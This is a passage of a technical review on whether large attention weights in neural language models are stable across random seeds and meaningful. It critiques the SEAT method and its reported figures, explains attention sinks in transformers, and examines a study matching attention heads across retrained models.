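Let $\alpha$ be a model's ordinary attention distribution on some text and $\tilde\alpha$ its SEAT distribution. Hu and colleagues require three things of every text:

- Similar predictions: the model predicts almost the same with $\tilde\alpha$ as with $\alpha$.
- Overlap: the $k$ tokens with the largest weights are mostly the same in both. In the experiments $k$ is 7.
- Resistance: adding any small vector $\delta$ to $\tilde\alpha$ hardly changes the prediction.

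None of these conditions mentions a random seed. Hu and colleagues argue that a new seed acts like noise added to the weights, so attention that is stable under any noise will also be stable under retraining. But the resistance condition limits how much the prediction changes when the weights change, not how much retraining changes the weights. A model could meet that condition and still produce a different heatmap with every seed.

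The condition even counts against the relevance claim. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal case as one where perturbations of any size leave the prediction unchanged. The prediction would then not depend on the attention weights at all, and Jain and Wallace treat that kind of insensitivity as evidence against attention as an explanation.

### The training objective

To find a SEAT, Hu and colleagues minimize a sum with one term per condition, averaged over the texts:

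$$D\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_k(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)+\lambda_1\max_{\|\delta\|\le R}D\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\tilde\alpha+\delta)\big).$$

$D$ is the binary cross-entropy, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 1,000. For the last term, an inner loop looks for the perturbation within radius $R$ that damages the prediction most, and an outer loop then adjusts $\tilde\alpha$. (The printed update rule has minus signs that would increase the last two terms. This is presumably a misprint.)

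The middle term stands in for the overlap, which gradient descent can't use directly because it only changes when two tokens swap places in the ranking. With $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-weighted tokens, it is

$$\mathcal L_k(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)=\frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t\in T_k(\alpha)}|\alpha_t-\tilde\alpha_t|+\sum_{t\in T_k(\tilde\alpha)}|\alpha_t-\tilde\alpha_t|\Big).$$

This is stricter than the overlap condition, since it penalizes a changed weight even if both lists contain the same tokens. Suppose ordinary attention puts 0.8 on "brilliant" and SEAT puts 0.5 there. The word is in both lists, but the difference of 0.3 still adds about 43 to the loss. For comparison, a prediction that gives two classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Hu and colleagues report that the overlap reached 93%, or about six and a half of the seven tokens, on both SST and Rotten Tomatoes, another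 set of film-review sentences.

The resistance term, by contrast, has little to do with particular tokens. Adding $\delta$ changes the total $S$ by $\sum_t\delta_t s_t$. If $R$ limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the largest possible change is $R\,\|s\|$, which does not contain the attention weights. With the encoder and output layer fixed, changing the weights can lower the resistance term only by making the prediction more extreme, where the sigmoid is flatter.

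Cross-entropy also directly favors extreme predictions. The cross-entropy between a prediction and itself is 0.61 at a probability of 0.7 but only 0.06 at 0.99. With a negligible $\delta$, the first and last terms together would move an ordinary prediction of 0.7 to about 0.90. Greater confidence alone can therefore increase resistance. Only the middle term ties SEAT to specific words, and it does so through the ordinary attention that Hu and colleagues set out to replace.

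### The plots for four datasets

Hu and colleagues compared seeds using a one-layer recurrent network (RNN) with 128-dimensional hidden states. They tested it on SST, Rotten Tomatoes, Hate (tweets labelled for hate speech) and Emotion (from a competition on emotion in tweets). The last two columns give their descriptions of the violin plots.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Test samples per class | F1, ordinary attention | Ordinary attention | SEAT |
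|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 909 / 912 | 0.811 | heavy tails | narrower, nearer zero |
| Hate | 23 | 1,252 / 1,718 | 0.553 | heavy tails | narrower, nearer zero |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 23 | 533 / 533 | 0.763 | no comment | narrower, nearer zero |
| Emotion | 91 | 558 / 358 | 0.663 | no comment | no comment |

A heavy tail means that the JSD is much larger on some samples than on most. The text describes the results for all four bins of a dataset together, so it doesn't show whether large weights were more stable than small ones, with ordinary attention or with SEAT.

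The Hate result is weak evidence because the models had barely learned the task. If the F1 score refers to the positive class, always answering "positive" would have scored 0.73 given the test set's class counts. There is little reason to expect models that score lower than that to share a focus.

The appendix gives numbers for only one retraining result, which is for BERT on the sentence "This film is just plain horrible". With ordinary attention, the attention weights from two runs have a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.008, and both runs predict a negative review with at least 97.9% probability. With SEAT, the JSD is 0.0000065. If the weights on the six words were nearly even, this would correspond to moving about 0.07 of weight from one word to another with ordinary attention, and about 0.002 with SEAT. A shift of 0.07 can change which word has the largest weight when the weights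 are nearly even, but it is a mild example of instability.

### The disagreement over SST

Wiegreffe and Pinter called attention on SST "surprisingly robust" to the random seed, while Hu and colleagues call it unstable. The conflict may come from an error in Hu and colleagues' text. They name SST and Hate when they report heavy tails, but they cite the panels labeled Hate and Rotten Tomatoes in the published figure. If the panel references are right and the dataset names are wrong, Hu and colleagues don't claim that ordinary attention is unstable on SST.

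In that case, the two papers may still be describing similar shapes. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the seeds with the far more distant weights from Jain and Wallace's search, which can make a violin plot look narrow. Hu and colleagues compared them with SEAT, whose values are close to zero, and this can make the same plot look wide.

The encoders also differ. A plain RNN presumably reads the sentence only from left to right, so its later hidden states carry evidence from earlier words and may be nearly interchangeable. If so, which of them gets the largest weight could be due to chance. A bidirectional LSTM also mixes words, but from both sides, and may put the largest weight on the same position more consistently. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check, because Hu and colleagues trained bidirectional LSTMs on SST for their other experiments, though they left them out of the seed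 comparison.

Two smaller differences could add to the spread. Hu and colleagues stopped each run based on its test-set F1, so their instances may have trained for different lengths of time. They also don't explain how they chose their test samples, and a few unusual sentences can create a tail.

I would put most weight on the panel mix-up and the different comparisons, since neither requires the models to have behaved differently.

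### What a JSD near zero could mean

The overlap condition limits how much agreement between seeds is possible, even though SEAT's values near zero look like agreement. The following argument uses only Hu and colleagues' definition, but they do not make it themselves.

Take two seeds. Let $A$ and $A'$ be the top-$k$ lists of their ordinary attention, and $B$ and $B'$ those of their SEATs. Suppose each SEAT shares a fraction $b$ of its list with its own model's ordinary attention. A token in both $B$ and $B'$ is either in both $A$ and $A'$, or missing from at least one of them. At most $(1-b)k$ tokens of $B$ are missing from $A$, and at most $(1-b)k$ tokens of $B'$ are missing from $A'$. Dividing by $k$ gives

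$$\frac{|B\cap B'|}{k}\;\le\;\frac{|A\cap A'|}{k}+2(1-b).$$

With $b=0.93$, the last term is 0.14, so if the ordinary lists from two seeds share 60% of their tokens, the SEAT lists can share at most 74%. The bound also holds for averages over many samples.

The maximum attention weight corresponds to $k=1$. If SEAT kept its own model's top word on 95% of samples, agreement between seeds on the top word could rise by at most 10 percentage points. The reported 93% is for lists of seven words, more than a third of an average SST sentence, so we can't tell from it how often the top word stayed the same.

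Where ordinary attention peaks on different words across seeds and SEAT keeps those peaks, a low JSD has to come from flatter weights, because flatter distributions are close to one another wherever they peak. SEAT would then look stable even though the top word still changed from seed to seed.

However, the training objective also discourages flattening. Suppose one model's ordinary attention puts 0.8 on "brilliant" and another's puts 0.8 on "moving", leaving at most 0.2 for "brilliant". If their SEATs had identical weights, at least one SEAT would differ from its model's ordinary attention by 0.3 or more on "brilliant". That would add at least 21 to its loss, far more than the prediction terms would normally reduce it. Successful training should therefore give the two SEATs different weights too.

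If SEAT's JSD really is near zero on samples where ordinary attention had large, conflicting peaks, the reason is unclear. Training may have failed to match the ordinary weights on those samples. Or Hu and colleagues may have fitted every SEAT to the ordinary attention of a single base model, so that the SEATs agree because they copied the same target. Hu and colleagues do not specify which ordinary attention they used for each retrained SEAT. Samples with large, conflicting peaks may also have been rare, with most of the heavy tails coming from moderate weights.

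Recording the top token and its weight for every sample and seed, under both ordinary attention and SEAT, would show whether SEAT makes the peaks recur across seeds or only flattens them. Sorting the samples by the base model's largest ordinary weight would keep the same samples in the same bins in both plots. If top-token agreement rises and the weights stay large, SEAT has made the peaks recur, but if agreement stays the same and the weights shrink, it has only flattened them. Each SEAT would need its own model's ordinary attention as its target, since a shared target would produce agreement by design.

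### Tests that do not involve retraining

Most of the paper's results come from disturbing the input of a single trained model, so they don't directly measure stability across seeds. In one test, Hu and colleagues added random noise to one token's vector. For the RNN on SST, the JSD between the attention before and after the noise was 0.019 with ordinary attention and 2.75 × 10⁻⁷ with SEAT. In another test, they used BERT to replace one, two or three words with synonyms.

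Several of these figures are hard to trust:

- Two of SEAT's JSD values are slightly negative, which is impossible for a JSD and suggests rounding error.
- SEAT's JSD values for BERT are identical whether one, two or three words change, and identical again for the largest amount of noise. The same is true of the five competing methods. Only the values for ordinary attention differ.
- For the bidirectional LSTM on SST, at the same noise level, SEAT's JSD is 0.00000016 in one table and 0.028 in another.

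In an experiment that removed terms from the objective, with the RNN on SST, the resistance term alone lowered the JSD under noise from 0.025 to 0.017, while the overlap term alone lowered it to 0.00000008. The second result is surprising because the overlap term only rewards similarity to ordinary attention. Ordinary attention reacts to noise, so a close copy of it should too, unless it copies the weights only on undisturbed text.

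Hu and colleagues also tested relevance by deleting the words with the largest weights and measuring how much the model's output fell. For the RNN on SST, it fell by 6.02 with SEAT and 5.74 with ordinary attention; for BERT, it fell by 0.497 and 0.003. These results support the view that SEAT gives the largest weights to words that matter, especially in BERT. But the test uses only the order of the weights, so it cannot show whether the largest weight is much larger than the others or only slightly larger.

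### Later versions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, add a second definition, SEAT++, to make the explanation itself more stable under perturbation. The original resistance condition constrains only the prediction. They report that SEAT and SEAT++ are both more stable than other methods under perturbations and randomness, with almost no loss of accuracy.

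Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, report similar gains for FGAI, a method for networks that process graphs instead of text. Both papers share authors with the original SEAT paper, so neither is an independent replication.

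## Large weights in transformers: confident heads and attention sinks

Most of the models discussed so far had only one or a few attention distributions per text. A transformer computes one for every token in every head, so it produces far more large weights. A 2019 study of translation models found that heads with large weights tended to be the important ones. Later work on language models found that many of the largest weights fall on the first token of the text, whatever that token is.

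### Confident heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate from English into Russian, German or French. Each encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They defined the confidence of a head $h$ as its average maximum attention weight:

$$c_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\ne\mathrm{EOS}}A^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

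Here $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives token $j$ when it processes token $i$ of the same sentence, and $N$ is the number of tokens in a set of held-out sentences. The maximum leaves out the end-of-sentence symbol (EOS), on the grounds that "it is not a real token", so a head that always puts 0.95 on EOS has a confidence of at most 0.05.

Voita and colleagues compared each head's confidence with its importance. They measured importance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the predicted word and divides the credit among the heads. Confidence and importance agreed reasonably well, except that the most important head in the first layer, which tended to point to the rarest words in a sentence, had a low average maximum weight. A head can therefore matter a great deal without concentrating its attention.

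Most of the confident heads were positional, meaning that at least 90% of the time their largest weight fell on the token just before or just after the current one. Every positional head had an average maximum weight above 0.8. These weights are useful to the model, but they carry little information about content. For example, when a previous-token head processes "moving" in "brilliant and moving performances", its weight peaks on "and", as it would on any other word in that position.

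Voita and colleagues tested how many heads the models needed by multiplying each head's output by an adjustable gate and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. On film subtitles, they could remove 44 of the 48 encoder heads and lose only 0.25 BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to a human translation. On a harder dataset, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. Heads with positional or syntactic functions, such as linking a verb to its object, were removed last. But the encoder kept training during pruning, and some of the remaining heads took over functions from the removed ones. The 44 heads may therefore have been useful before pruning.

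This is the best early evidence that large weights in transformers are meaningful, though it concerns heads rather than individual weights. A head that alternates between peaks of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same confidence as one that always peaks at 0.5. The comparison was also between language pairs, not seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that retrained Pythia models, which are openly available language models, developed previous-token heads at a similar stage of training but often in different layers.

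### Weight with nowhere useful to go

Excluding EOS anticipated a problem that became prominent in 2023, when Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink". They wanted language models to process endless text while storing only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the models' predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were no longer stored, and that keeping four of them solved the problem. Those tokens carried almost no meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) notes that others had described the same pattern in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

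To see why sinks form, it helps to separate three vectors that a transformer head computes from each token's hidden state. Queries and keys determine the weights, and value vectors determine what the head passes on. The model adds the head's output $o_i$ to the hidden state $x_i$ of the token it is processing:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+o_i,\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At most positions there is no apostrophe, and the steps from there to a sink are as follows:

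1. The best output would be close to zero, so that the hidden state stays as it is.
2. Softmax cannot make all the weights small, because they must sum to 1. Lowering every score by the same amount changes nothing, since the common factor cancels.
3. If the scores are all similar, the head adds the average of the value vectors, which is an irrelevant mixture of the text.
4. If one token has a high score for almost every query and a value vector close to zero, most of the weight goes to that token and the head adds almost nothing.

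Training can produce such a token, and the first one is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the apostrophe head processes "performances" in "brilliant and moving performances", with a marker at the start of the text. The marker's value vector is (0.1, 0). The four words have the value vectors (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (4, −3), each with a Euclidean length of 5. With equal weights of 0.2, the output is (3.22, 0.80), which has a length of 3.3. If the marker's score is 4 higher than the others', its softmax weight is 0.932 and each word's is 0.017. The output shrinks to (0.37, 0.07), which has a length of 0.37.

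| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.932 | 0.1 | 0.093 |
| Each of the four words | 0.017 | 5 | 0.085 |

The marker has about 55 times the weight of any word but contributes about as much to the output as each word does. A heatmap of the weights would show one dark token, even though the products in the last column are almost equal.

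If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and still outputs almost nothing, that token's value vector has to be small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit on its length. Suppose the sink token $s$ receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can then cancel at most $\epsilon V$ of the sink's contribution, so

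$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With the numbers in the example, the limit is 0.77, compared with 5 for the words.

Real models fit this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens on average. Its key vectors were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which was enough to give a high score. In Gemma's apostrophe head, the opening marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

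The recurrent classifiers from 2019 could not have used this kind of sink, because their weighted average went straight to the output layer with no earlier hidden state added to it. If nearly all the weight had gone to a vector close to zero, the total $S$ would also have been close to zero, and the predicted probability close to 0.5. Sinks in transformers are therefore no reason to dismiss large weights in those classifiers.

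### Removing the need for a sink

If sinks form because softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, they should disappear when a head has another way to output nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this by training language models of about 60 million parameters with different attention mechanisms. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

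| Attention mechanism | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights not required to sum to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The extra key in the second row belongs to no token. Once it was available, 73.3% of heads used it as their sink and none used the first token. The last two rows use the same function, so the difference between them comes from requiring the weights to sum to 1.

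When Gu and colleagues replaced the extra key's zero value with a fixed vector of length 20, only 1.5% of heads still had their sink on that key, and 25.9% had it on the first token. This is the most direct evidence that sinks depend on small values, because the extra key remained available and only its contribution to the output changed. In a model with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention without rescaling reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

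A related change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which has the same effect as adding a token whose score and value are both zero. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that, in a simplified task with one relevant token, ordinary softmax heads that missed it had to put their weight on irrelevant tokens, and that this change reduced those weights.

Gated attention instead multiplies the output of the attention step by a factor that depends on the input and can be close to zero. Rizwan and colleagues summarize the results of Qiu and colleagues (2025), who measured a model with 15 billion parameters. Without gating, the model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A separate gate for each head reduced the average to 4.8%, while a gate with one score shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%. This difference would be expected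 if different heads need to switch off at different times.

Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in their own models of about one million parameters. Gating reduced the average weight on the first token from 0.316 to 0.261, well within the variation between seeds. But the gates in their models were open most of the time, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model. The gates had probably not learned to close, in which case the result doesn't count against the explanation.

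The prediction task also affects how much attention goes to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same softmax model either to predict a token at every position or to give a single answer at the end. The average weight on the first token was 0.316 with prediction at every position and 0.049 with a single answer, while accuracy was almost the same. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also reports almost no sinks when training counted only errors on the last token. A model that predicts at every position has many positions where a given head has no useful information to add.

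### Sinks across model families

Attention sinks appear in many families of language models. Using texts of 64 tokens, Gu and colleagues found sinks on the first token in 99.0% of heads in Llama 3 8B, 97.5% in Mistral 7B and 77.0% in GPT-2 XL. They also found some in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters. Barbero and colleagues report strong sinks in about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B.

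These peaks depend little on the words they fall on. When Gu and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens, 91.2% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink on the first token. When they used a single repeated token instead, the sinks disappeared, because Llama then computes the same hidden state at every position. GPT-2 XL adds a learned vector for each position, and 62.3% of its heads kept their sink on the first token when the input was one repeated token. Swapping the vectors for the first and fifth positions moved the sink to the fifth token in most of those heads.

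Sinks form during training, though not always at the same pace. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and they were weak or absent when training data were very limited. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found first-token heads in language models from about 100 million parameters upwards, but never in the first two layers. A companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), follows three larger models through training. In one, the share of first-token heads rose gradually to 57.8%. In another, it rose from 7.4% after 117 billion tokens of training to 70.3% after 264 billion. Xu's threshold of 30 times an even share is lower than that of Gu and colleagues. In a text of 256 tokens, it equals a weight of about 0.12.

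The families also produce the same pattern through different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and notes that models lacking one or another of these components still have sinks. The pattern is also consistent mainly at the first token. Some models also have sinks on full stops or line breaks, but Gu and colleagues note that these vary from model to model and usually have no fixed position.

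### Three runs with different seeds

Model families differ in data, architecture and size as well as in seed, so comparing them is not equivalent to a retraining study. The comparison still makes some recurrence likely. Every family started from different random parameters, so if the seed often determined whether a large model had a sink on its first token, we would expect to find large models without one. This inference applies to the model as a whole. Testing whether a particular head keeps its sink after retraining requires matching heads between models.

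The only direct figures found come from three runs by Rizwan and colleagues, with the same architecture, data and settings. The average weights on the first token were 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. To interpret them, one needs to know what evenly spread attention would give. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at position $t$ an even share is $1/t$. Averaged over positions 2 to 96, this is

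$$\frac{1}{95}\sum_{t=2}^{96}\frac1t\approx0.044.$$

Two of the runs gave the first token nine to ten times an even share of attention, and the third gave it only twice as much as an even share. When the models had to predict only the final answer, the three runs gave it 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050, close to an even share. Rizwan and colleagues instead compare their figures with 1/96, or about 0.010, which makes every sink look stronger than it is.

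So sinks did not recur reliably with the same settings, but I would not extend this to large language models. There were only three runs, and the models had barely learned their artificial retrieval task. They answered 32.0% of questions correctly, while guessing among the candidate answers in the text would have scored 25%. Training lasted only 1,500 steps, and sinks can form late and suddenly, so the third run may have ended before its sink developed. Training all three for longer would show whether the difference between seeds lasts.

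### One pattern, two functions

A sink can also pass information on. Fesser and colleagues distinguish heads that use a sink to output almost nothing from heads that use it to broadcast, which means adding much the same vector to many tokens. In both, one token gets nearly all the weight, but in a broadcasting head the sink's value vector is about as long as those of other tokens. If the marker in the apostrophe example had the value vector (5, 0) instead of (0.1, 0), the weights would be the same, but the output would be 4.9 long instead of 0.37.

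Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a transformer for images. Sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and sinks with ordinary values in the deeper ones. They then changed the values to test the distinction:

- For do-nothing sinks, setting the value to zero had little effect on the final representations, while giving the sink an ordinary value disrupted them. So did removing the attention to the sink.
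- For broadcasting sinks, removing the contribution did have an effect. Replacing the value with that of another sink did much less damage than replacing it with that of an ordinary token.

The second function works differently in language models that read from left to right. In an image model, every part of the image can pass information to the sink, which can then distribute it. In a left-to-right language model, the first token attends only to itself. If every text opens with the same marker, its value vector in a given head is the same for every text. A broadcast from the marker can therefore only add a constant vector, and nothing about the text can reach the output through it. Only the amount of weight on the marker can vary with the text. (The encoders that Voita and colleagues studied read in both directions, so their EOS symbol could have served either function.)

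### A peak can have a function without marking relevant content

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep deep models from mixing information between tokens too much. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' representations much more when the opening marker was missing. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they report finding both.

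Ablation experiments support the same answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes ablating one head at a time and measuring the change in the probability of the correct token. Many of the heads with the largest effects, especially early in training, were sink heads. The researchers then filtered out these heads to study more interpretable ones, much as Voita and colleagues had excluded EOS.

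However, the function doesn't require a peak. The models with sigmoid attention had no sinks and did about as well as ordinary ones, at least up to one billion parameters. A head seems to need some way to contribute little, and in a softmax model a large weight on a token with a small value vector provides one.

A peak on a sink may carry information about the text. In the apostrophe head, a large weight on the opening marker indicates that the previous token is not an apostrophe, so the head has nothing to respond to. But someone who reads the heatmap as showing which token was important would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the marker.

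Sinks therefore show more clearly than the recurrent classifiers that a peak can recur without marking a relevant word. If two instances of a language model both put 0.9 on the opening marker, the peak has recurred, and their JSD stays low even if their weights on the words are completely different. If one puts 0.08 on "brilliant", 0.01 on "moving" and 0.01 on "and", while the other swaps the first two weights, the JSD is 0.031. Removing the marker and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises it to 0.310.

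Sorting transformer attention by maximum weight would put many such distributions in the highest bin, which could look stable mainly because of the sinks. Leaving out the first token would remove the most common sink but not those on punctuation, and rescaling the remaining weights can make an inactive head appear focused. Recording the length of each value vector along with its weight would be better. In the apostrophe example, the marker has 93% of the weight but only 21% of the total once each weight is multiplied by its vector's length, close to the 20% it would have if five tokens shared the total evenly. A broadcasting sink would still stand out by this measure, so it would also be necessary to replace its value vector and check whether the prediction changes.

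## Attention heads matched across retrained language models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small language models in 26 configurations to find out whether the same attention heads appear under different random seeds. Twenty-four of the configurations have 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads each, and they trained 50 instances of each configuration on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two are versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small, with five instances each and 9 billion tokens. They did not sort anything by maximum attention weight, so their results bear on large weights only indirectly.

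### Why the heads need matching

A recurrent classifier with one attention layer produces one attention distribution per text, so two instances are easy to compare. In a transformer, the third head of layer 5 in one instance has no particular relation to the third head of layer 5 in another. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their parameters doesn't change what the model computes. Eight heads can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and the seed affects which order training produces. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary for this reason.

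Bali and colleagues chose to compare attention weights because these refer to the same tokens in every instance and so need no such alignment.

### The stability score

For one prompt, a head's attention distributions form a matrix with one row per token. Bali and colleagues take a head $h$ in a base model $m$ and proceed as follows:

1. Lay out the head's attention matrix as one long vector, do the same for a head $j$ in the same layer of a retrained instance $n$, and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no token pair in common.
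2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the retrained instance and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all $N-1$ retrained instances.

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^{(m)}_h(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big)$$

Here $A(p)$ is the attention matrix for prompt $p$, and $P$ is the set of prompts. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, which include story openings, recipes, customer support chats and bits of code.

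### Middle layers, long prompts and weight decay

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. The other deep models had a similar dip, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the models with 8 and 12 layers.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but some of the fall comes from how similarity is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head's attention matrix has the same first row. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first, their second rows also match, because the previous token is then the first token, but all later rows differ. The cosine similarity of the two matrices is therefore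 $2/T$ for a prompt of $T$ tokens, or 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

Training with AdamW instead of Adam substantially raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), while barely changing how well the models predicted text. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters a little at every step, which is called weight decay. For GPT-2-small, however, the published settings also give AdamW twice Adam's learning rate, so weight decay may not account for all of the difference.

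Bali and colleagues then switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They found that within deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, but they describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy", which is unsurprising with as few as eight heads per layer. Sinks could produce this pattern. A head that uses a sink to output almost nothing would get a high stability score, and switching it off would do little harm. This explanation is untested, and switching off some sink heads in other models had large effects.

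### Three ways to score 0.70

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights because it works with squares. A row with all its weight on one token counts 20 times as much as a row spread evenly over 20 tokens. In the extreme case where two heads put all their weight on a single token in every row, the cosine equals the share of rows in which that token is the same for both heads. A score of 0.70 would then mean that their top tokens match in 70% of rows, which directly measures whether a peak recurs.

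Real heads are less extreme, and the score becomes ambiguous:

| Row in one instance | Row in another | Same top token? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | yes | 0.988 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | no | 0.971 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | yes | 0.802 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | no | 0.258 |

If the first token in the first pair is a sink, it hides the disagreement about the other tokens, as it can with the JSD. Without the sink, the cosine would be 0. Two heads that put 0.6 of their attention on the first token in every later row, and the other 0.4 on different tokens, still score about 0.69 on a long prompt, so a score of 0.70 can also come from heads that share only a sink.

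Flat attention is the third possibility. The second pair in the table has different top tokens but still scores 0.971. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of larger language models, so flat attention or a fixed positional pattern seems a more likely explanation than sinks for the near-perfect score in layer 1. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

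### What the best match would score by chance

Choosing the best match raises the score even if the heads are unrelated. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 8 candidates would average 0.64, and the best of 16 would average 0.68. Averaging over 49 retrained instances doesn't remove this increase, because each value being averaged is already a maximum.

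Bali and colleagues also ran a second version of their test, which lets a head match any head in any layer. They write that the scores were slightly higher "simply due to the larger candidate pool". In the example above, the best of 64 candidates would average 0.73. Bali and colleagues do not report what scores either version would give by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examine the same problem in comparisons of whole layers, where researchers often report the best-matching pair. They shuffle one model's samples so that these no longer correspond to the other's, take the maximum again, and repeat this many times. The shuffled maxima show how similar the best-matching pair would look by chance. After this correction, much of the previously reported similarity between large models disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation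 Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies each shuffle to all layers at once, which keeps a model's layers aligned with one another.

A baseline for attention heads could compare a head's matrix for one prompt with another head's matrix for a different prompt, cut to the same length, and search for the best match as before. This would be especially useful for testing the hypothesis about large weights, because a previous-token head or a head with a first-token sink would score just as well on mismatched prompts. Its pattern hardly depends on the words. Only the part of the score above the baseline would show that two heads respond alike to the text.

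Bali and colleagues' paper already has a partial baseline, a measure of how similar each head is to the other heads in its own layer. Heads were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) also found that heads in the same layer of BERT often have similar attention distributions. If all eight heads in a layer are nearly the same, any of them will match well, so a high score is weak evidence about individual heads. The lower scores in the middle layers might then partly reflect how hard it is to find a good match there. A score of 0.70 among very different heads could even be better evidence of a real counterpart than 0.95 among nearly identical ones.

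The matching also allows several heads to share a partner. If a base model has eight sink heads in a layer and a retrained instance has only one, all eight can match that one and score close to 1. When the retrained instance's heads are matched to the base model's, its seven other heads may have no good match. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) and *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) pair each head with exactly one other, choosing the best overall assignment, because they align models to combine them. Bali and colleagues consider one-to-one pairing unnecessary for their purpose, but it would show that seven sinks are missing.

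Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. That would help explain how instances with different heads make similar predictions. However, they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the heads with a different measure, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA is above zero and rises when the vectors are long relative to the number of samples. The vectors here have 512 or 768 entries, so if each of the 100 prompts supplied only one sample, chance alone could produce a high value.

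### Query norms and sharp attention

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of a layer associated with low stability. One was the size of its query weights, the parameters that turn a token's hidden state into the query. Layers whose query weights had a larger Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) tended to be less stable.

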